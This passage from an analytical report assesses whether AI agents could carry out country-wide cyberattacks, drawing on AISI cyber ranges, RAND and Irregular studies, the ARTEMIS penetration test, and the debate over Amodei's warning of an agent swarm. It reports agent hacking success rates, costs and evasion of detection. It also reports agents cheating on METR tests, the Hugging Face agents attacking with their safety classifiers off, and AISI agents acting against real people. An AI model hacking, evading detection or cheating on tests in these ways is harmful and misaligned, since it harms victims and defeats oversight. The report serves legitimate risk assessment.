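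Agents could now do much of the programming, but they can't easily get centrifuges to practise on, and the details of a particular plant may not be online. A state that already has spies and test equipment would therefore gain more from agents than a small group without either. Stuxnet's makers also wanted the damage to look like ordinary faults, and an attacker who didn't mind discovery would have an easier job. So the limit Lindsay identified is weaker for crude damage, but it largely holds for precise physical effects.

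Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that attackers want speed, intensity (the amount of damage) and control over the effects, but improving one tends to weaken the other two. Hackers have to work inside systems that other people designed and can change at any moment. Learning such a system takes time, hurrying leads to mistakes, and attempting more damage raises the risk that something fails or a defender notices. Maschmeyer examined the five major disruptive cyber operations in Russia's conflict with Ukraine and found that this trade-off had limited the strategic value of all five.

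Cheap labour from AI agents would probably loosen this limit more than the others. If a thousand agents could study a thousand networks at once, an attacker could prepare faster without giving up as much intensity. Control would improve less, because an agent would still have to predict how an unfamiliar system will react, and practising on the real system may reveal the attack.

The trade-off also matters only to attackers who care about control. States usually do, because damage can spread to their own companies. NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia, also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. A reckless group, or an agent that nobody directs, could give up control and keep the speed and intensity. Such an attack might badly disrupt a country's ordinary computers, but it would be much less suited to making industrial equipment dangerous, which requires precise control.

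### The dispute over Amodei's botnet

Some of the same objections came up again in September 2026, when Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might take over the internet. His reasons were that AI was improving faster, mainly because it had begun helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group.

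In *The agents that could take over the internet — or not*, Sabin (2026) collected responses from security specialists. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they get from the concept to reality. Amodei does explain why he expects agents to become more capable, but we can't infer from faster progress how a swarm would keep control of millions of computers while their owners tried to remove it.

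Sabin also points out that the Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, turned off. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial product would do the same, but a better one to what agents might do in a laboratory or when someone runs an open-weight model without filters.

Numa Dhamani of iVerify thinks even agents would find it nearly impossible to take over the entire internet, because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, replied that swarms could already do "many billions in damage" by compromising a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, added that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause meaningful disruption.

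Dhamani and Madduluri can both be right, because they are talking about different outcomes. The internet's variety is a strong objection to the word "entire", but it is less reassuring for a country where nearly all hospitals or banks depend on the same few suppliers. A recent experiment shows how far an attack can spread within a single product. Researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build a program that could hijack accounts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with more than a billion users, and spread to each victim's contacts. But losing a messaging account is much less serious than losing electricity, and a supplier that discovers an attack can often send a repair to all its customers at once.

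Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of computing power. He told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs little to run, but a swarm needs AI models and the hardware to run them. A provider can cut off an attacker who rents a commercial model, and an attacker who uses an open model has to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

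Operating costs may constrain an attacker less than they seem to. If an agent costs $1 an hour to run, a swarm of 100,000 agents working continuously for 30 days would cost $72 million, which is too much for most criminals but affordable for many governments. The attacker also wouldn't need one agent for each hijacked device, because ordinary software could handle the routine work and leave the difficult decisions to the agents. Cost therefore limits the number of networks a swarm can analyze in depth more than the number of devices it can control.

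The critics make the stronger case about seizing the whole internet. But they have not shown that damage on the scale Amodei described is out of reach, because an attacker could cause it without that much control. Lloyd's estimates that one major attack on a payments system would cost about $1.1 trillion over five years, which is more than Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions.

### Attack, defence and shared weaknesses

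Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and Just Security concedes that it isn't yet clear which side will benefit more from agents. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them, and defenders fix whatever they find. On average, attackers then have this many flaws to use:

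100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is 9 when *p* is 10%, rises to 25 at 50%, and falls back to 9 at 90%. Better AI helps attackers until both sides find half the flaws, and then helps defenders.

If repairs are slow, the number of usable flaws may never fall. Suppose only half of all computers receive each fix. The average number of usable flaws is then 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2), which keeps rising until it reaches 50, when both sides find every flaw. In that case, better AI never starts to favour defenders, however good they are at finding flaws. The example leaves out a great deal, including monitoring and backups, but it shows why giving defenders early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, solves only part of the problem.

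Many essential organisations are slow to fix security flaws. According to Just Security, regional utilities, healthcare providers and open-source maintainers already struggle to follow current best practice. AI can add to their work. The open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after low-quality, AI-generated reports overwhelmed it. Operators of industrial equipment may also have to stop a plant before they can update it. The country-wide risk therefore depends more on how many hospitals and water companies fall behind than on how well the best defenders do.

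Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Banks, phones and government networks rely on many of the same cryptographic methods, even if they have little else in common, so a serious weakness could reduce the protection that the internet gets from its variety. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

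The statement is evidence that AI research can uncover weaknesses in shared foundations, but not that anyone could use them against a country. Keeping the findings secret gives defenders time only until someone else makes the same discovery, and it prevents outsiders from checking how serious the weaknesses are.

### A risk model and its guesses

Few of these arguments come with numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to supply some for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risk. They estimated the yearly financial loss from nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI, by multiplying four quantities:

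expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with made-up figures, 50 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by half, the loss grows to about $253 million, roughly five times as much.

Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into as many as 14 steps and multiplying the chances of completing each one, given success at the step before. An attack with ten steps, each with an 80% chance, succeeds about 11% of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 90%, that rises to about 35%. An agent that is slightly better at every step can therefore be more dangerous than one that is perfect at only one step.

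The estimates of AI's effect are for attackers with a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The best results used, as of October 2025, were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimates also cover a future model that could solve every task.

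Human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, an attack on small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed the answers with the others and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. The team then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to get a spread of possible losses.

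| Attack | Attacker | Expected loss with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | Amateur | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Data theft | Lone professional | Higher |
| Sale of stolen access | Lone professional | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Criminal group | Higher |
| Ransomware, small company | Criminal group | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | Criminal group | Lower |
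| Sabotage, small infrastructure site | State team | Higher |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure site | State team | Higher |
| Espionage | Top state team | Lower |

In some scenarios the increase came mostly from AI bringing in more attackers, while in others it came mostly from AI making attackers more successful or the damage greater. The two decreases may be due more to the method than to AI. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled hackers, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimates, which removed some of the rare, very expensive outcomes and so lowered the average.

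The infrastructure results are the most relevant to country-wide attacks. The simulated experts thought that 2025 models could not meaningfully help with sophisticated attacks on large sites, but that a model able to solve both benchmarks probably could. With such a model, more attackers targeted large sites, although the number of successful attacks rose less there than at small sites. AI has improved so much since October 2025 that the results for this stronger model are probably now a better guide than those for the 2025 models.

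Many of the inputs are guesses. The no-AI figures draw on police, government and industry data, but attackers don't publish their failures and many victims don't report attacks. The link between a benchmark score and success in a real attack is a matter of judgement, because nobody has data to verify it. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human and simulated experts gave similar chances of success, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The results for the other eight scenarios, which only the simulated experts assessed, may therefore be too low.

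Other assumptions push the results up. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve in response. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

A country-wide attack by agents would be especially hard to fit into this model. The model measures AI's effect as a change from a starting level, which is zero for an attack that has never happened. Murray's team encounters this problem in its example of amateurs attacking the controls of a uranium-processing plant. The model also adds up losses over a year, so it counts a thousand hospital outages spread over twelve months the same as a thousand on one night, when ambulances would have nowhere to take patients. It measures all harm in dollars, which the team chose for simplicity, though it acknowledges that attacks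 on infrastructure could kill people. The team suggests modelling extreme losses separately and giving decision-makers the probability that harm will exceed a set amount. If that estimate also counted deaths, it would be much easier to compare with the limits in California's law.

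## Tests of agents in simulated networks

Much of the evidence that agents can break into computer systems comes from tests on networks that belong to the testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023 and has repeatedly had to build harder tests. By December 2026, the best models could take over a carefully secured simulated company network without human help. But none of AISI's simulated networks had a security team trying to stop the models.

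### How testers build and score the tasks

In 2023 many evaluators tested models by grading their answers to written questions. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, AISI often gets only a short time with a new model before release, so it wanted tests that could run automatically. It went straight to capture-the-flag tasks, adapting public ones and commissioning new ones.

To build such a task, testers set up a small system with a weakness and put a piece of text, called the flag, where an agent can read it only by exploiting that weakness. The agent passes if it returns the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task several times and report the share of attempts that succeeded. They also limit the agent's computing by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) it can read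 and write.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks are suitable for someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, while the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience in security.

A cyber range is a larger test that more closely resembles a real break-in. AISI's experts build a network of machines and services with security flaws, arranged so that an agent generally has to finish one step before attempting the next. The agent starts with a connection to the network, so these ranges don't test the earliest part of an intrusion. Testers record how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end.

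AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Its 32 steps run from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them, although it estimated 14 hours in an earlier paper. "Cooling Tower", AISI's main test of OT, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

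Models that score well on separate puzzles may still score poorly in a simulated network. When the testing company Irregular introduced its multi-stage test, *CyScenarioBench*, it reported that models often did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put those tasks in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors.

### Results on the first two ranges

Agents improved at the puzzles first. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, and none completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a comparison The Decoder reported soon afterwards, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, but the difference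 was within the margin of error.

Models took longer to complete the ranges. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and none finished either range. The best run of The Last Ones reached step 22. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three.

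Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which is a later saved version of the same model, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1.7 steps on average with 10 million tokens | Not completed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens, 16 with up to 100 million | Not completed |
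| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 runs completed, 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs completed | No completion reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 runs completed | 3 of 10 runs completed |

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three completions in ten runs are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The newer checkpoint's true success rate may therefore be much less than double the older one's, or more than double.

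Mythos Preview's early failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence about how well it could handle industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range. The newer checkpoint completed the range in three of its ten runs, which is better evidence. Those completions make it hard to argue that agents can't attack industrial controls at all, but they come from one short, simulated system.

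### What a long chain does to the odds

Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose that each of 32 steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and that a single failure ends the attack. The chance of finishing is then:

*p*³²

An agent that is 95% reliable at each step finishes about 19% of the time, rising to about 52% at 98% reliability and 72% at 99%. Under the same assumptions, an agent would only need to improve from about 96% to 98% per step to complete six runs in ten instead of three. AISI counts steps because completions can stay at zero for a long time while agents steadily improve, and then rise very quickly.

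Real agents can usually retry a failed step, which makes them much more likely to finish. If the agent with 95% reliability gets two tries at each step, both fail only 0.25% of the time, and its chance of finishing rises from 19% to 92%. An agent with 80% reliability would finish fewer than one run in 1,000 without retries, but about 77% of runs with three tries at each step.

Those figures assume that every try has the same chance of success, which overstates the agent's chances if it doesn't know how to do something. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the scores whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. In the second case, recovering from mistakes helps more than repeated tries, since an agent that notices its mistake can go back and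 take another approach.

Retries are also free in an undefended range, whereas on a real network each failed try might alert somebody. Let *d* be the chance that defenders shut the agent out after a failed try. If the agent can otherwise retry as often as it likes, its chance of getting through each step is:

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

With no defenders, an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tries at each step always finishes eventually. If defenders shut it out after 10% of its failed tries, it finishes all 32 steps about 45% of the time. If they shut it out after half of its failed tries, it finishes only about 2% of the time. So an agent with a perfect score on an undefended range could still do very poorly on a closely monitored network.

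Even a success rate of about 2% might be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which organisations it hits, because 1,000 attempts on similar networks would succeed about 23 times. But an attacker who needs to get into one particular power company would probably fail.

### More computing and newer models

Agents do better when testers let them use more computing, which leaves room for more retries. In AISI's study of seven models, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. The person running the agent can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill.

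Each further gain takes more tokens than the last, though. On its capture-the-flag tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added five points, for example, an agent would need 16 times as many tokens to go from 40% to 60%. A low limit can also lead testers to underestimate a model. AISI reported that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took as many as 50 million.

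Extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, according to The Decoder. Much of hacking therefore suits agents, because they can usually tell whether an attempt to get into a system has worked. Damaging machinery at a distant plant may suit them less well, because they might not be able to see what their commands did.

Newer models also get further with the same computing. With 10 million tokens, average progress on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 in 18 months. An attacker can benefit from both trends by spending more on today's model or by waiting for the next one.

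### How fast the length of tasks is doubling

AISI measures the pace of progress using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI estimates time horizons for the best models of each period and fits an exponential curve to them.

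In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 a year, and the faster rate by about 5.9. Going from 16 minutes to a working month of 160 hours requires a little over nine doublings, which would take roughly six years at the slower rate and three and a half at the faster one.

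Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Either way, Ee and colleagues' guess of 2028 to 2030, which relied on the eight-month rate, now looks too late.

The tasks were also too easy for the two models. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with the low token limit. AISI kept that limit partly because success rates without it were so high that it couldn't calculate a time horizon.

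The human completion times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest tasks. But the estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the models released before Mythos is left out. METR's data imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

By June, evaluators of software skills had also run into the problem that agents may cheat. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% reliability to be about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. These weren't hacking tasks, but cheating could distort any automatically marked test in which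 an agent can get the right answer in a way that the testers didn't intend.

US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing advanced models, and the testing company Irregular released a new cyber benchmark in late June, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

### Zero Energy

In response, AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent's goal is to gain administrative control of the research network. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in the earlier ranges, didn't deliberately include an attack path.

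The range took five months to build. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with a larger budget or different instructions. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

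Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be due to chance.

News reports focused on the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Some reports also compared the five hours of hacking with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

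How the agents worked may matter more than how long they took. Given only a goal, they formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do in its earlier ranges. AISI's result is also an example of an agent planning and running a whole attack from a general goal, which OpenAI's announcement of the Critical rating did not include.

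Several features of the test made it easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the set-up gave the agents access to internal systems from the start. They had no login details but were in roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold, so the test measured their ability to move through a network more than their ability to get into one. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so an ordinary user of the released model couldn't expect the same results.

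The cost nevertheless weakens the argument that the need for computing power would limit swarms. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 10,000 successful attacks on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million. Real networks differ from one another, and this figure doesn't include the cost of staying inside them for months. But most governments and at least some criminal groups could afford the computing needed to break in.

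AISI has not yet published a Zero Energy result for a model from another company. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released up to September, and reported that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests. Those scores can't be compared directly with AISI's.

### Tests on real products

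Irregular has tested GPT-6 Astra in a different way. In its FrontierCyber suite, the agent gets a security goal to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, and Irregular plants no flaws. The company works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, and carried out this evaluation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
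|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long, multi-stage attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but its estimates were only roughly right, since both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones.

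Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's result and OpenAI's claim that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, probably partly because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Astra also broke into a common browser's code in Irregular's test, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox, which normally stops such an attack from reaching the rest of the computer. AISI's network was well designed, but the agents started with unintended access and one protection was missing. Astra can clearly defeat many strong defences, but the results conflict on whether it can defeat all the layers of a very well-protected system at once.

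The evasion scores matter most for persistence. Astra was far better than its predecessor at long attacks and at finding flaws, but hardly any better at avoiding detection. An agent that fails half of the evasion tasks might still do great damage before anyone reacts, but it would have much more trouble staying in thousands of networks for months, as Amodei's persistent botnet would have to.

### How far open-weight models lag

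Developers can't supervise or withdraw open-weight models, so the time defenders have to prepare depends on how soon these models catch up with closed ones. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The shorter gap applies to short tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on capture-the-flag tasks, but on the ranges it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for hacking even when it was new. Open models are therefore further behind on long attacks, which matter more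 for a country-wide campaign, but AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

Open models also cost less. A run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts would help if the failures were random, but not if the model got stuck at the same step every time. The models' built-in safeguards barely slowed AISI's tests.

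If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns against relying on such projections, because the open-weight models it tested had caught up only with closed models from before the big jump in April. A few months is very little time for organisations that are already slow to fix security flaws.

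### What the simulations leave out

Some differences between a range and reality make the tests harder than attacks on real networks. Zero Energy had no careless employees to deceive and few of the old, forgotten machines that accumulate in real companies, and the agents had no internet access or human help. AISI had good reason to be careful about internet access, because it had found in July that agents in another of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. It calls the Zero Energy scores "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better set-up or a bigger budget could improve them.

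The tests are too easy because nobody responds to the attacks. In April, AISI acknowledged that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, lacked common defensive software and didn't penalise an agent for setting off alerts. It planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines but, as Zorz notes, no people or AI systems responding to the attack. It is more realistic than the earlier two, but AISI still can't tell from it whether the agents could stay hidden or keep their access once somebody started looking for them.

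Other researchers have also asked for tests with defenders, including the research organisation RAND in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, offers some early evidence. The agents it tested got past some of the defences on individual machines but left warning signs when under pressure from defenders. Their results varied a lot from run to run, and they struggled with long chains of steps after the initial break-in. The paper came out in June, before either Astra model, so its findings about long chains are probably out of date. Irregular's flat evasion scores suggest the finding about warning signs may have stayed true for longer.

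Real operations also last much longer than tests. An expert may need weeks or months to complete an operation, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than a day and ended as soon as the agent gained control. The runs didn't test whether it could keep control if the owners changed passwords, rebuilt machines or repaired the flaw it had used. Each of AISI's ranges also simulates a single organisation, so the scores don't show how well agents could coordinate attacks on hundreds of organisations that warn one another.

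The later tests have added the least evidence about physical damage. Zero Energy contains only IT, so Cooling Tower is still the only AISI range with a simulated industrial system. OT varies so much from site to site that an agent that can operate one simulated plant may be unable to operate another. Taking control of a simulated controller also doesn't show how real machinery would respond.

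## Tests of agents against people and on live networks

Simulated networks don't show how much AI would help an attacker with little skill, and they lack the clutter of a network that people have used for years. Researchers have therefore run trials with volunteers and attacked real systems with permission. Agents did well in most of these tests, but the tests were short, and only one organisation is known to have removed the agents from its network.

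### RAND's two studies

Two studies that RAND published within a month of each other in 2026 seem to disagree. The earlier one, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), was commissioned by AISI and measured uplift in a randomised trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains (series of linked hacking tasks). Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI.

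The AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant and could easily have been due to chance.

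That does not show that AI had no effect. Suppose the trial had 80 novices, split evenly, and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. The true gain could then plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to almost 40 percentage points, and a gain near the top of that range would worry network defenders.

Novices benefited most at the start of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it helped with every later task. The models' safeguards also hindered users. Half of those with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

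In June, RAND reported that an agent had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, while the people in the trial had had eight hours to work on them. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used with two models from early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The whole set cost less than $20 to run. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process froze. RAND concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now complete tasks that technically trained people using chatbots had failed to complete.

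The 2026 models were better, and they carried out the attacks themselves rather than advising a person. RAND's comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. A novice who gets advice from a chatbot can misunderstand it, misapply it or not know what to ask when it fails, so even good advice may not lead to a successful attack.

The June study also had no novices. RAND inferred from the simplicity of the instructions that novices could do the same. That is reasonable, but a real beginner would still have to choose a target and notice when the agent was stuck. The challenges were easier than taking over a company's network, too. Opus 4.6 solved all of them but didn't finish AISI's first simulated company network. RAND predicts that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

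RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier work against the same target. An organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore be cheaper for the next agent to attack.

A large hacking contest offers some evidence that skill still matters when people direct the agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 teams without them attempted up to 36 challenges over 72 hours, and the AI teams completed significantly more. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the gains went to experienced teams and that less skilled ones did worse. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more. The contest teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other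 ways. RAND's later result suggests that beginners may do better by letting the agent work on its own.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ARTEMIS, an agentic offensive framework they had built, against ten security professionals. The test took place on the live computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. The team gave each professional $2,000 and an account with a student's privileges, and asked them to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted towards the comparison.

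The researchers scored each flaw by how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit. They tested two versions of ARTEMIS and six existing agents, three of which found nothing because they refused the task or stalled. These are some of the other results:

| Tester | Flaws reported | Share valid | Score | Place out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
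| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent (a research framework), GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

The study's two most striking claims are about different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18-an-hour version beat only five.

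GPT-5 finished seventh, eleventh or fifteenth, depending on the software that directed it. RAND's trial, where people with AI help struggled, also used GPT-5. The tasks were different and each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, but the result suggests that some 2025 models could already do skilled work on their own. Newer models alone therefore probably don't explain RAND's turnaround.

ARTEMIS and the professionals had different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it had trouble with a graphical interface. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an older server that no professional could exploit. When the researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main problem was noticing what to attack, and newer models may well be better at that.

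ARTEMIS could also investigate several machines at once, with up to eight sub-agents working in parallel, whereas one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Working in parallel would help an attacker who wanted to cover many machines. But in a sustained operation, an intruder also has to build on the access it gains. The best professionals more often used a flaw to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on.

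The test provides little evidence about avoiding detection, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. It was also shorter than most professional tests of this kind, which last one to two weeks. Lin and colleagues tested only ten professionals, too few for reliable statistical comparisons.

### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

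AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a copy of the cloud platform its researchers use. The copy held no real data but had the same defences and monitoring as the real platform, and the weaknesses the models found were also present in the real platform.

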